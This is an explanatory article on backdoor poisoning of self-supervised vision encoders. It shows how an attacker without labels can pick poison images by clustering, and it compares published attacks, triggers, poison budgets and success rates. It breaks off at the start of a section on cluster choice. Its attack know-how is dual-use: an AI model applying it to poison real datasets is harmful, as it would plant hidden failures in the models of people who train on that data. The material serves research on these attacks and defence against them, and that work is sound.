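# Backdoor poisoning of self-supervised vision models without labels: how the poison set is chosen

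## Self-supervised vision models, backdoors and how an attack is measured

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a vision model on images without labels. The training task comes from the images themselves, such as recognizing that two crops come from the same photograph. The resulting network, called an encoder, turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features, that usefully describes what the image shows. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images so that the trained model works normally on ordinary images but fails on images with the trigger.

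Backdoor attacks on image models usually rely on labels, because the attacker has to put the trigger mostly into images of one class for the model to associate it with that class. In the workshop paper *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) proposed two ways for an attacker with only unlabeled images to try to find images that mostly share a class. One sorts the images into clusters, and the other looks for a group of images that resemble each other and differ from their nearest neighbors outside the group. How well either method replaces labels depends on how the victim's encoder learns and what counts as success.

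Encoders trained on large unlabeled collections are widely used. In the introduction to *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) name DINOv2, Meta's image encoder, and CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, as landmark models that came out of contrastive learning, a core branch of self-supervised learning (SSL). They add that industry and academia collect the training data mainly by crawling the web, which gives outsiders a chance to insert altered images. They do not count how many people use these models. CLIP's captions are also a form of supervision that DINOv2 does not use.

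### Learning from two views of one image

Contrastive learning works on a batch of B images at a time. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping at random, distorting the colors and blurring. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and the views of all the other images are negatives. The encoder turns each view into features, a small network called the projection head turns the features into a vector z, and a loss function compares the z vectors. Training adjusts the weights so that the z vectors for views of the same image move closer together and those for views of different images move apart.

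The usual loss is InfoNCE, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It amounts to a multiple-choice question: given one view, pick its partner out of a line-up with one right answer and many wrong ones. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\ell(z_i, z_j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2B} \mathbf{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

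Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ belong to the two views of one image. The function sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. The sum runs over all 2B views in the batch. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 0 when k = i and 1 otherwise, so the sum excludes the comparison of a view with itself and keeps the partner and 2(B−1) negatives. The temperature τ is a positive number the trainer sets; the smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct partner, and the negative logarithm turns it into a penalty that approaches zero as the probability approaches one.

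A batch of two images makes four views, so each view has one partner and two negatives. Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each negative, with τ = 0.5. The fraction is then $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8} + 2e^{0.2})$, or about 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the encoder gave all three candidates the same similarity, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10. At τ = 0.1, the original similarities give a loss below 0.001, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training.

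Anything that two views share and other images lack can lower this loss, even if it is unrelated to the object in the picture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) discuss color as an example in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Most crops of one photograph have a similar distribution of colors, so they conjectured that a network trained on crops alone can match views by color histogram and learn little else. Distorting the colors removes this shortcut. A trigger that survives in both views can provide a similar shortcut.

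### Six training methods

Wang and colleagues tested their attack on six SSL methods, three that use negatives (SimCLR, MoCo v2 and MoCo v3) and three that do not (BYOL, Barlow Twins and DINO). Some writers, including Dai and colleagues, class BYOL as contrastive learning even though it uses no negatives. A method without negatives needs another way to prevent collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same vector for every image. A collapsed encoder is useless, even though it matches every positive pair perfectly.

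**SimCLR**, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, takes its negatives only from the current batch, so their number depends on the batch size. A batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. After training, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

**MoCo v2**, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020), uses the same kind of loss but takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from earlier batches. A second encoder, called the momentum encoder, computes these vectors. Its weights are a slow moving average of the main encoder's weights, which keeps old and new entries comparable. Because the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size, ordinary hardware is enough.

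**BYOL** trains an online network to predict a target network's output for a different view of the same image. The loss is 2 − 2·sim(prediction, target output). The target network's weights are a moving average of the online network's weights, and only the online network has a predictor, the small extra network that makes the prediction. The loss would be minimal if both networks collapsed to the same constant output for every image. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) saw no such collapse in their experiments in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, and they hypothesize that the combination of the predictor and the slow-moving target prevents it.

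**Barlow Twins** compares the components of the vectors across a whole batch. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute a matrix $\mathcal{C}$ whose entry $\mathcal{C}_{ij}$ is the correlation between component i in one set of views and component j in the other, and minimize

$$\sum_i (1 - \mathcal{C}_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \mathcal{C}_{ij}^2$$

The left-hand sum makes each component agree across the two views. The right-hand sum, with weight λ, makes different components carry different information. A constant output cannot meet both conditions. The method works with batches as small as 256.

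**DINO**, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains a student network to match the probability distribution that a teacher network outputs for a different view of the same image. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. To prevent collapse, DINO shifts the teacher's outputs by a running mean (centering), which stops one component from dominating, and lowers the teacher's temperature (sharpening), which stops the distribution from becoming uniform.

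**MoCo v3** (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) returns to InfoNCE. It drops the queue, which gains little once batches are large (around 4,096 images), and takes negatives from the batch, as SimCLR does. It keeps the momentum encoder and adds a prediction head like BYOL's. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* introduced the method to study Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, unlike older convolutional networks.

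### The linear probe

An encoder outputs features and not class names. To see what the features are worth, researchers freeze the encoder, compute the features of some labeled images, and train a linear classifier on them. This is the linear probe. For an image x with features f(x) it computes one score per class and picks the highest:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_c \left( w_c^\top f(x) + b_c \right)$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w_c$ and the offsets $b_c$. A linear rule can draw only flat boundaries, so a probe does well only if the encoder already separates the classes. Chen, Fan and colleagues report probe accuracies on ImageNet of 67.5% for MoCo v2 and 61.9% for SimCLR, both with batches of 256 and 200 passes through the data. Caron and colleagues found that probe accuracy varies a good deal with settings such as the learning rate. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training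 the encoder on the labeled images.

Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They trained the encoder on nine tenths of each training set, without labels, and the probe on the remaining tenth, with labels. They put the trigger only in the encoder's training images. Because the probe's training data never contains the trigger, any backdoor in its predictions must come from the encoder, which places triggered images in a region of feature space that the probe has learned to classify as, for example, "truck".

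### Backdoors, triggers and the poison set

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard definition of a backdoored network as one that performs well on ordinary inputs, including those the user holds back for checking, but misbehaves on inputs with a property the attacker has secretly chosen, called the trigger. Its best-known example is a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds if inputs with the trigger get any wrong answer. *BadNets* assumes that the attacker runs the entire training, as a cloud provider might. In data poisoning proper, the attacker can alter training images but does not control the training.

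Two triggers matter for what follows. The BadNets trigger is a small patch that covers some pixels. Wang and colleagues used a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, where an image has 32 by 32, so it covers less than 1% of the area. On ImageNet-100 they pasted a fixed patch at a random position, with sides one sixth as long as the image's, or about 3% of the area. The Blend trigger, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a second picture p into the whole image x:

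$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\, x + \alpha\, p$$

The blend ratio α sets how strongly the overlaid picture shows. Wang and colleagues used a Hello Kitty drawing at α = 0.2, which leaves it visible like a watermark. Random cropping can remove a patch entirely, but it always leaves some of a blended overlay.

The poison set is the set of training images that receive the trigger. Its size M is the poison budget, and the poison rate is M divided by the number of training images. Wang and colleagues used default rates of 6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet-100. With ten and a hundred equal classes respectively, both rates amount to 60% of one class. An attacker who wants to fill the poison set from a single class therefore has to find more than half of that class.

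### What the attacker knows about labels

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides attacks on labeled data into two broad families, dirty-label and clean-label. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes both the image and its label. For example, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a dog and labels it "truck", so the model learns that the trigger means truck. The drawback is that anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) made this objection in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and used images with plausible labels. In a clean-label attack like theirs, the attacker knows the labels and changes only the images, for example by adding the trigger to pictures of trucks that are already labeled "truck".

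Wang and colleagues add the no-label attack, where the attacker knows and changes only the images. SSL ignores labels during training, so an attacker gains nothing by altering them, but a clean-label attacker can still use them to decide which images should get the trigger. Without labels, the attacker has to choose from the images alone. Any method for choosing them can be compared with two references. The baseline is random poisoning, which adds the trigger to images drawn at random. The upper reference is a label-aware backdoor, which draws the whole poison set from one known class.

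### Four measures

The class consistency rate (CCR) describes the poison set before any victim has trained on it. It is the share of the set that belongs to its most frequent true class:

$$\mathrm{CCR} = \max_c \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of image i. A poison set of ten images with eight trucks, a cat and a dog has a CCR of 80%. Computing it takes the true labels, so researchers can report the CCR of an attack but a no-label attacker cannot check it.

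The other measures describe the victim's model, meaning the encoder together with its probe h. Let there be n test images $x_i$, and let $T(x_i)$ be the same image with the trigger. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{poison accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(T(x_i)) = y_i]$$

The attacker wants clean accuracy to stay high, so that the user notices nothing, and poison accuracy to drop. The attack success rate (ASR) measures whether the errors all point the same way. For a class c it is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to c:

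$$\mathrm{ASR}_c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq c \text{ and } h(T(x_i)) = c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq c]}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \max_c \mathrm{ASR}_c$$

Wang and colleagues take the highest rate over all classes because an attacker without labels cannot name a target class. An attacker with a target class would report the rate for that class.

Suppose a test set has ten images: four cats, three dogs and three trucks. Without the trigger, the model classifies nine correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. With the trigger, its predictions are as follows.

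| True class | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Answer "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (4 images) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog (3 images) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck (3 images) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The model still classifies one dog and three trucks correctly, so poison accuracy is 40%. Seven images are not trucks, and the model labels five of them "truck", which gives "truck" a rate of 5/7, or 71%. The rate for "dog" is 1/7, or 14%, and for "cat" it is 0/6. The ASR is the largest of these, 71%. The three real trucks count towards poison accuracy but not towards the ASR, because the attacker gains nothing when a truck is labelled "truck". Since such images still count as correct, even a perfect attack does not usually reduce poison accuracy to zero. With ten classes of equal size, a model that labels every triggered image "truck" is still right 10% of the time.

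An ASR should be compared with the rate expected without a working backdoor. If a model guessed at random on triggered images, each class would receive about 1/C of the images from other classes, where C is the number of classes. That is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNet-100, though the maximum over classes is somewhat higher because the rates vary by chance. An ASR of 12% is therefore close to chance with ten classes but well above it with a hundred. The same baseline applies to the CCR of a random poison set.

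ASR can fall below chance, though, because a model that ignores the trigger still classifies most images correctly and puts them in a wrong class only through ordinary mistakes. This could explain why random poisoning of BYOL on CIFAR-10 yielded an ASR of only 6.12%. The formula counts those mistakes as successes, since it does not subtract the errors the model would have made anyway. Taking the maximum also means choosing the class after seeing the results, which could overstate the success of an attack that only amplified an existing confusion, such as between cats and dogs. But Wang and colleagues report that in all their experiments except those with random poisoning, the class with the highest ASR was also the most frequent class in the poison set.

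## From attacks that need a target class to an attacker without labels

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, believed they were the first to study backdoors in vision models trained without labels. Their attack, which later papers call SSL-Backdoor, still requires the attacker to know which images belong to the target class. The attacker picks a class, such as Rottweilers, and pastes a small colored square onto pictures of that class before the victim collects them.

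### Poisoning half of one class

The main experiment used ImageNet-100, which has about 1,300 training images per class. The team pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch at a random position on half the images of the target class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They trained an encoder on this poisoned dataset and fitted a linear probe on 1% of the labeled data, none of it poisoned. Then they pasted the patch on the validation images and counted false positives, meaning images of other classes that the model assigned to the target. They repeated this for ten pairs of target class and patch. The ASR is the average false-positive count divided by 4,950, the number of the 5,000 validation images that belong to other classes.

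| SSL method | Clean accuracy after poisoning | False positives, clean model | False positives, backdoored model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 60.1% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |
| MAE | 64.6% | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |

The attack worked on the three methods that pull two views of an image together. One of these, MSF, extends BYOL by also pulling a view toward the nearest neighbors of its partner. The patch had almost no effect on Jigsaw, which learns by reordering shuffled pieces of an image, or RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Neither compares views. Their features are also much worse, so a user who switched to them would lose more than half of the accuracy. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden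 parts of an image. It kept its accuracy and the attack largely failed, but the team fine-tuned the whole MAE model because a linear probe did badly on so few labels. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the fine-tuning weakened the backdoor.

Results varied widely between target classes. With BYOL, the number of triggered images misclassified as the target ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks, or from 6% to 74% of the images that could have been misclassified this way. With MSF and Rottweilers as the target, only 14 images were classified as Rottweilers, yet accuracy on triggered images was 39%, against 54% for a clean model. The trigger disrupted the model without steering it to the intended class, which would be a partial success for an attacker with no target class but a failure for one who had chosen Rottweilers.

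Success also depends heavily on how much of the class carries the patch. When the team poisoned the whole class (1% of the dataset), MoCo v2 produced 1,683 false positives instead of 461. At 0.05% of the dataset, or about 65 images, the backdoored model hardly differed from a clean one. In the first version of the paper, Saha and colleagues' main setting was to poison every image of the target class, which they conceded was not feasible in practice.

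The poisoned images do not have to belong to a single class. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Saha and colleagues poisoned all the Rottweilers and found that the five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds. They then poisoned a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to tigers, again 0.1% of the dataset. Half of the ten most frequent wrong answers were kinds of cat. A poison set of similar-looking animals can therefore tie the trigger to a broader category, which helps an attacker who has no labels but can group images by appearance.

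### Why the encoder links the trigger to the class

The first version of the paper attributed the attack's success to cropping. A random crop can include the patch in one view and leave it out of the other, and training the model to match the two views would then link the patch to the dog. For the published version, the team tested this by changing training so that only one view of each poisoned image had the patch. MoCo v2 then gave 52 false positives on average, much closer to the 23 of a clean model than to the 461 of the normal attack.

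Saha and colleagues now think the attack works because both views of an image contain the patch. The patch looks nearly the same in each view, so the encoder learns to detect it as an easy way to match them. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers in the training data, the encoder comes to treat it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. Their test is evidence against the cropping explanation but does not prove this one.

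In 2023, Li, Pang and colleagues repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. With the patch at random positions, the attack success rate was between 33% and 53%, depending on the self-supervised learning method. When they always put the patch in the lower right corner, where random crops often cut it off, the rate fell to about 11%, which is chance level.

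Li and colleagues also offer a simple model of the link. Let x be a clean image of the target class, r the trigger and $x_*$ the image with the trigger. They assume that the encoder f roughly adds the two up:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\beta)\, f(x) + \beta\, f(r)$$

The weight β, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the trigger dominates. Training raises the similarity between $x_*$ and its other view $x_*^+$, which expands to

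$$f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) = (1-\beta)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \beta^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \beta(1-\beta)\left[ f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+) \right]$$

The first term matches the two views of the dog, and the second matches the two views of the trigger. The bracketed term produces the backdoor, because raising it moves the trigger's features toward the dog's. Its weight β(1−β) is largest at β = 0.5 and falls to zero at β = 0 and β = 1, so the backdoor fails if the trigger is very faint or so strong that it obscures the dog.

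To check this, Li and colleagues found the 100 clean images nearest to each triggered image in feature space. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of these neighbors from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The ASR followed the same pattern with some delay. In a supervised attack, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there, because a label ties the trigger directly to the class.

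### What later attackers have to know

Li and colleagues used this reasoning to design CTRL, which replaces the patch with a faint repeating pattern in the color channels. The pattern covers the whole image, so every crop keeps some of it. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CTRL reached an ASR of 85% on SimCLR, 62% on BYOL and 75% on SimSiam, which resembles BYOL but has no moving-average network. The patch reached 33%, 46% and 53%, respectively. The pattern doesn't depend on the target class, but the attacker needs a small set of images from that class to add it to.

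The attacker's choice of images within the target class also matters. Li and colleagues compared a random draw from the class with the images closest to its center in feature space, and with a selection spread across it. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the random draw gave an ASR of 85%, the central images 57% and the spread-out ones 31%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, no selection rule was best in every case. So a group of very similar images is not necessarily the best poison set, even if they all belong to the target class, and methods that choose images by similarity could be somewhat less effective as a result.

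Other attacks build composite images so that two crops of the same image can show different things. As Dai and colleagues describe it, PoisonedEncoder (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) combines a picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify with a reference picture from the target class. If each crop captures a different picture, training pulls their representations together. The attacker must know in advance which inputs to attack and which classes the victim will use. CorruptEncoder (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places an object of the target class and a trigger in separate parts of a background image. The attacker needs a few pictures of that object and must also know the victim's later task.

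This is compatible with the test by Saha and colleagues, in which a trigger in only one view did almost nothing. In their test, the view with the trigger also showed the dog, so the encoder could match the two views by the dog and ignore the trigger. In a composite, one crop may contain the trigger and none of the object. The encoder can then match the crops only by giving the trigger and the object similar features.

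The third of these attacks comes from Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. They put the trigger on an arbitrary picture, say of a panda, and set it beside a reference picture from the target class. Besides linking the trigger to the target, they want the encoder to disregard the panda. Let u be the features of the reference picture, scaled to length 1, and v those of the triggered panda. Splitting v into a part along u, of length a, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it gives

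$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

With a = 0.6, shrinking the remainder's length from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the similarity from 0.6 to 0.95. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks worked only on a. Their attacker needs as many reference pictures of the target class as there are poisoned images, about 650 on ImageNet-100, but doesn't need to know the victim's network or training method.

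BLTO, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), optimizes the trigger. According to Dai and colleagues, the attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's encoder on poisoned data, then adjusts a second network that generates triggers so that the encoder places triggered images near the target class, and repeats the two steps. This requires labeled examples of the target class and a lot of computation. All of these attacks, from the plain patch to BLTO, start from images the attacker knows belong to the target class.

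### How well these attacks hold up

Most of the success rates above come from the people who designed the attacks. Dai and colleagues ran all six in one framework, with the same network (ResNet-18) and four SSL methods: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned 1% of the images and chose "truck" as the target class. Chen and colleagues had run five of the six on ImageNet-100 a year earlier, with the same four SSL methods and 0.5% of the images poisoned. The table gives the range of ASR across the four methods.

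| Attack | CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | near chance | 34–70% |
| PoisonedEncoder | near chance | not run | not run |
| CTRL | 10–98% | near chance | 0–5% |
| CorruptEncoder | near chance | not run | 20–55% |
| BLTO | 91–93% | about 10 points lower | 32–78% |
| Noisy Alignment | 88% to nearly 100% | 85% to nearly 100% | 65–97% |

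CTRL's success can depend heavily on the victim's training method. On CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 98% with SimCLR, 93% with SimSiam and 66% with BYOL, but failed completely with MoCo v2. Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder to the choice of target. They say both attacks assume that the unlabeled training data contains no images of the target class, whereas CIFAR-10 contains thousands of clean images of the target class, trucks, which counteract the false link. Yet Chen and colleagues achieved an ASR of up to 55% on ImageNet-100 with an improved version of CorruptEncoder.

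The two teams' results differ most for the plain patch on ImageNet-100, and patch size is a likely reason. Chen and colleagues used the original 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. Dai and colleagues kept the patch at a fixed size across datasets and attribute its failure to how tiny it is on the larger images. Their clean encoders were also weaker on this dataset, with accuracies between 32% and 51%, against 66% to 80% for the poisoned encoders of Chen and colleagues. Their near-zero result therefore reflects this configuration more than patches in general.

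BLTO's figures need a different correction. Chen and colleagues found that its trigger on CIFAR-10 resembles the target class so strongly that it fools even a clean encoder 80% to 90% of the time. After subtracting the clean encoder's rate, they attribute only 9 to 18 points to the poisoning. Dai and colleagues did not subtract this rate. Chen and colleagues have an interest in the criticism because they propose their own attack, but the objection would apply to any optimized trigger.

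Dai and colleagues also measured how close triggered images lie to one another in feature space. They computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images from various classes, before and after adding the trigger to every image. For SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10, the trigger raised the average by 0.16 with SimCLR and by 0.05 with MoCo v2, even though the ASR with MoCo v2 was only about 13%. For encoders trained on other, clean datasets, the increase was at most 0.04 with SimCLR and 0.02 with MoCo v2. An encoder can apparently learn to group images by the trigger even when they aren't reliably classified as the target class.

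Dai and colleagues state this as a general pattern, but it doesn't hold in all their results. Triggered images did not move noticeably closer together in the cases where the attack failed outright, which were SSL-Backdoor and CTRL on ImageNet-100 and CTRL with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10. The comparison would also be stronger with a clean encoder trained on CIFAR-10 itself, since encoders trained on other data may respond differently to the same patch.

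### An attacker who cannot label the data

Wang and colleagues drop the assumption that all these attackers share. Their attacker has a complete clean copy of an unlabeled dataset compiled by someone else, but has neither labels nor the expertise to make them. The attacker may choose up to M images, add the trigger to them, leave the rest unchanged and publish the altered dataset, for example as an unofficial mirror. The victim downloads the dataset and trains an encoder on it. One example they give is CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron microscope images of cells, which most people could not sort into meaningful classes.

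An attacker without labels has no target class to aim for, so the attack is untargeted. Wang and colleagues use the term "pseudo target class" for the class that receives the most triggered images, and the attacker may never learn which class that is.

An attacker who poisons an encoder often does not know what the victim will use it for, so giving up the target class is a smaller loss than it seems. Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The classifier labeled 56% of clean images correctly but only 21% of triggered ones. When the new task did not include the target class, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as "bus" or "train" instead of "truck".

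Semi-supervised learning, in which the victim has labels for a small part of the training images, gives an attacker more to exploit. The training program typically uses the labeled images to predict labels for the others, then trains the model on those predictions. If the attacker adds the trigger to images that the program will label "truck", the model learns the link between the trigger and that label directly. Self-supervised training uses neither real nor predicted labels, so the model can learn the link only from what the poisoned images have in common.

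### Why random images should not work

The model of Li and colleagues suggests why random poisoning should fail. Averaged over a poison set of M images, the part of the equation that pulls the trigger toward the images becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(r)^\top f(x_i^+) = f(r)^\top \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x_i^+)$$

The trigger moves toward μ, the average of the features in the poison set. Suppose an encoder maps cats to (1, 0), dogs to (0, 1), trucks to (−1, 0) and ships to (0, −1). If all the poisoned images are trucks, μ is (−1, 0) and the pull toward trucks has full strength. If a quarter comes from each class, μ is (0, 0) and the pulls cancel out. With 70% trucks and 10% of each other class, μ is (−0.6, 0), so a poison set with some mistakes still pulls the trigger toward trucks.

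Real encoders do not space their classes so evenly, and the average of a random sample need not be exactly zero. The term that matches the two views of the trigger also remains, whichever images carry the trigger. The encoder may therefore learn to recognize the trigger and group triggered images together without tying the group to a class, so random poisoning could still do some damage. In the one such test by Saha and colleagues, poisoning a random 5% of ImageNet-100 lowered accuracy on triggered images by about five points.

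Triggered images can be close together even when the ASR is low. This fits this account, since it suggests that a model can recognize the trigger without linking it to a class. It does not test the account, however, because Dai and colleagues took the images for SSL-Backdoor from one class. A proper test would poison random images and measure both the closeness and the ASR.

### How many images the attacker needs

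Wang and colleagues set their default budgets to 60% of the size of one class. On CIFAR-10, where the encoder trains on 45,000 images, or 4,500 per class, the budget is 2,700 images. If the attacker picks these at random, about 270 will come from each class rather than all from one.

ImageNet-100 has 100 classes of about 1,300 images each, or about 130,000 in total, which agrees with Saha and colleagues' statement that 5% is about 6,500 images. The encoder trains on about 117,000 of them, so the budget is about 700 of the 1,170 training images in a class. The first version of their paper gives a total of 120,000, which would lower the budget to about 650.

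A poison rate is hard to interpret without the number of classes. Dai and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, which is a tenth of one class, but 1% of ImageNet-100 would be a whole class. Chen and colleagues give their rate as 0.5% for both datasets, but they poisoned about 2,500 images of CIFAR-10, which is 5% of the dataset and half of one class. Their patch attack therefore used about five times the poison rate of Dai and colleagues, and it reached an ASR of 40% to 69%, compared with 13% to 39% for Dai and colleagues.

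By this measure, Wang and colleagues give their attacker a generous budget, slightly more than the half class that Saha and colleagues allow. The larger budget also makes selection harder. An attacker who needs 100 trucks can take the most obvious ones, but one who needs 2,700 out of 4,500 has to find many unusual trucks without picking up cars and ships.

### How realistic the attacker is

Whether anyone could alter 60% of a class depends on how the images reach the victim. Saha and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, describe an attacker who posts images on the web, waits for a program to collect them, and controls no other images in the dataset. Saha and colleagues mention a model trained on a billion images from Instagram. If one in a thousand of those showed a truck, the attacker would need to supply 600,000 images to poison 60% of the trucks. They suggest that a few hundred poisoned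 images might be enough in a very large dataset, because the number may matter more than the share, but they did not test this.

Chen and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Terzis (2022) in which poisoning one millionth of the training data was enough in an extreme case. The models in that work were trained on images with captions. An attacker who writes the caption can name the target class in it, so the figure does not apply to models trained on images alone.

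An attacker who republishes a whole dataset does not have this problem, since a program can alter 600,000 files as easily as 600. Wang and colleagues point out that official downloads of large datasets can be slow or require permission, so some users turn to unofficial copies. The attack depends on the victim trusting such a copy, and anyone who compares it with the original publisher's checksums will notice the change. The owner of a dataset is in an even better position to alter it. Dai and colleagues propose that owners add a weak backdoor as a watermark, so they can later show who trained on their data. In their method, the owner also starts from a few images of a known class.

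The assumption that the attacker cannot label anything is harder to defend for the datasets in the experiments. Anybody can recognize a truck, and at two seconds per image, a person could look through 27,000 CIFAR-10 images in 15 hours and find about 2,700 trucks. Finding 700 images of one ImageNet-100 class would mean looking through about 70,000 images, which would take 39 hours. An attacker willing to spend a working week could use the label-aware attack. The assumption makes more sense for datasets like CEM500K, where sorting images takes training in biology, but Wang and colleagues tested their methods only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

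## Choosing the poison set by clustering

An attacker who cannot name the classes can still sort images by how much they resemble each other. In the simpler of their two methods, Wang and colleagues let a clustering algorithm divide the unlabeled images into groups and treat each group as if it were a class. The number of an image's group is its pseudolabel. The method has four steps:

1. The attacker runs every image through a selection encoder, a clean network trained without labels, and records the features. Wang and colleagues use SimCLR by default.
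2. The K-means algorithm sorts the feature vectors into K clusters.
3. The attacker sets aside every cluster with fewer images than the poison budget M and takes the smallest of the rest.
4. The attacker draws M images at random from that cluster and adds the trigger to them.

The encoder matters because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues clustered 26 image datasets in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) and found that raw pixels, or features from an untrained network, gave clusters with almost no relation to the labels. In the code that Wang and colleagues published, the selection encoder trains on the same images that the attacker later poisons, so its features fit the dataset well. Training the encoder takes much longer than selecting the poison set, which took 9.3 seconds on one graphics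 card once the encoder was trained.

### How K-means works and where it gets stuck

K-means represents each cluster by its centroid, the average of the feature vectors in it. It begins with K starting centroids and then alternates between assigning each image to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of its images. It stops when nothing changes. Both steps reduce the same quantity, or at least never increase it:

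$$\phi = \sum_{l=1}^{K} \sum_{x_i \in C_l} \lVert f(x_i) - \mu_l \rVert^2$$

Here $C_l$ is cluster l, $\mu_l$ its centroid and $f(x_i)$ the features of image i. A low φ means compact clusters. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues, 2025) explains that finding the lowest φ is computationally intractable in general, and that K-means instead reaches a local minimum, a grouping that neither step can improve even though a better one may exist. Which local minimum it reaches depends on the starting centroids.

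For example, suppose an encoder places two trucks at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and two ships at (4, 0) and (4, 1), and K is 2. If the algorithm starts with one truck and one ship as centroids, it separates the trucks from the ships and φ is 1. If it starts with the two trucks, it assigns each ship to the truck with the same second coordinate. The centroids move to (2, 0) and (2, 1), every image is nearest to its own centroid, and the algorithm stops with φ = 16. Each cluster then holds one truck and one ship, so the CCR is 50% instead of 100%.

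If the program picks two of the four images at random as starting points, they belong to the same class a third of the time. The usual remedy is k-means++, which de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, calls the most popular way to choose starting centroids. It picks the first centroid at random and each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first is the truck at (0, 0), the other three images have squared distances of 1, 16 and 17, so k-means++ still picks the other truck 1 time in 34.

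### Why the smallest cluster

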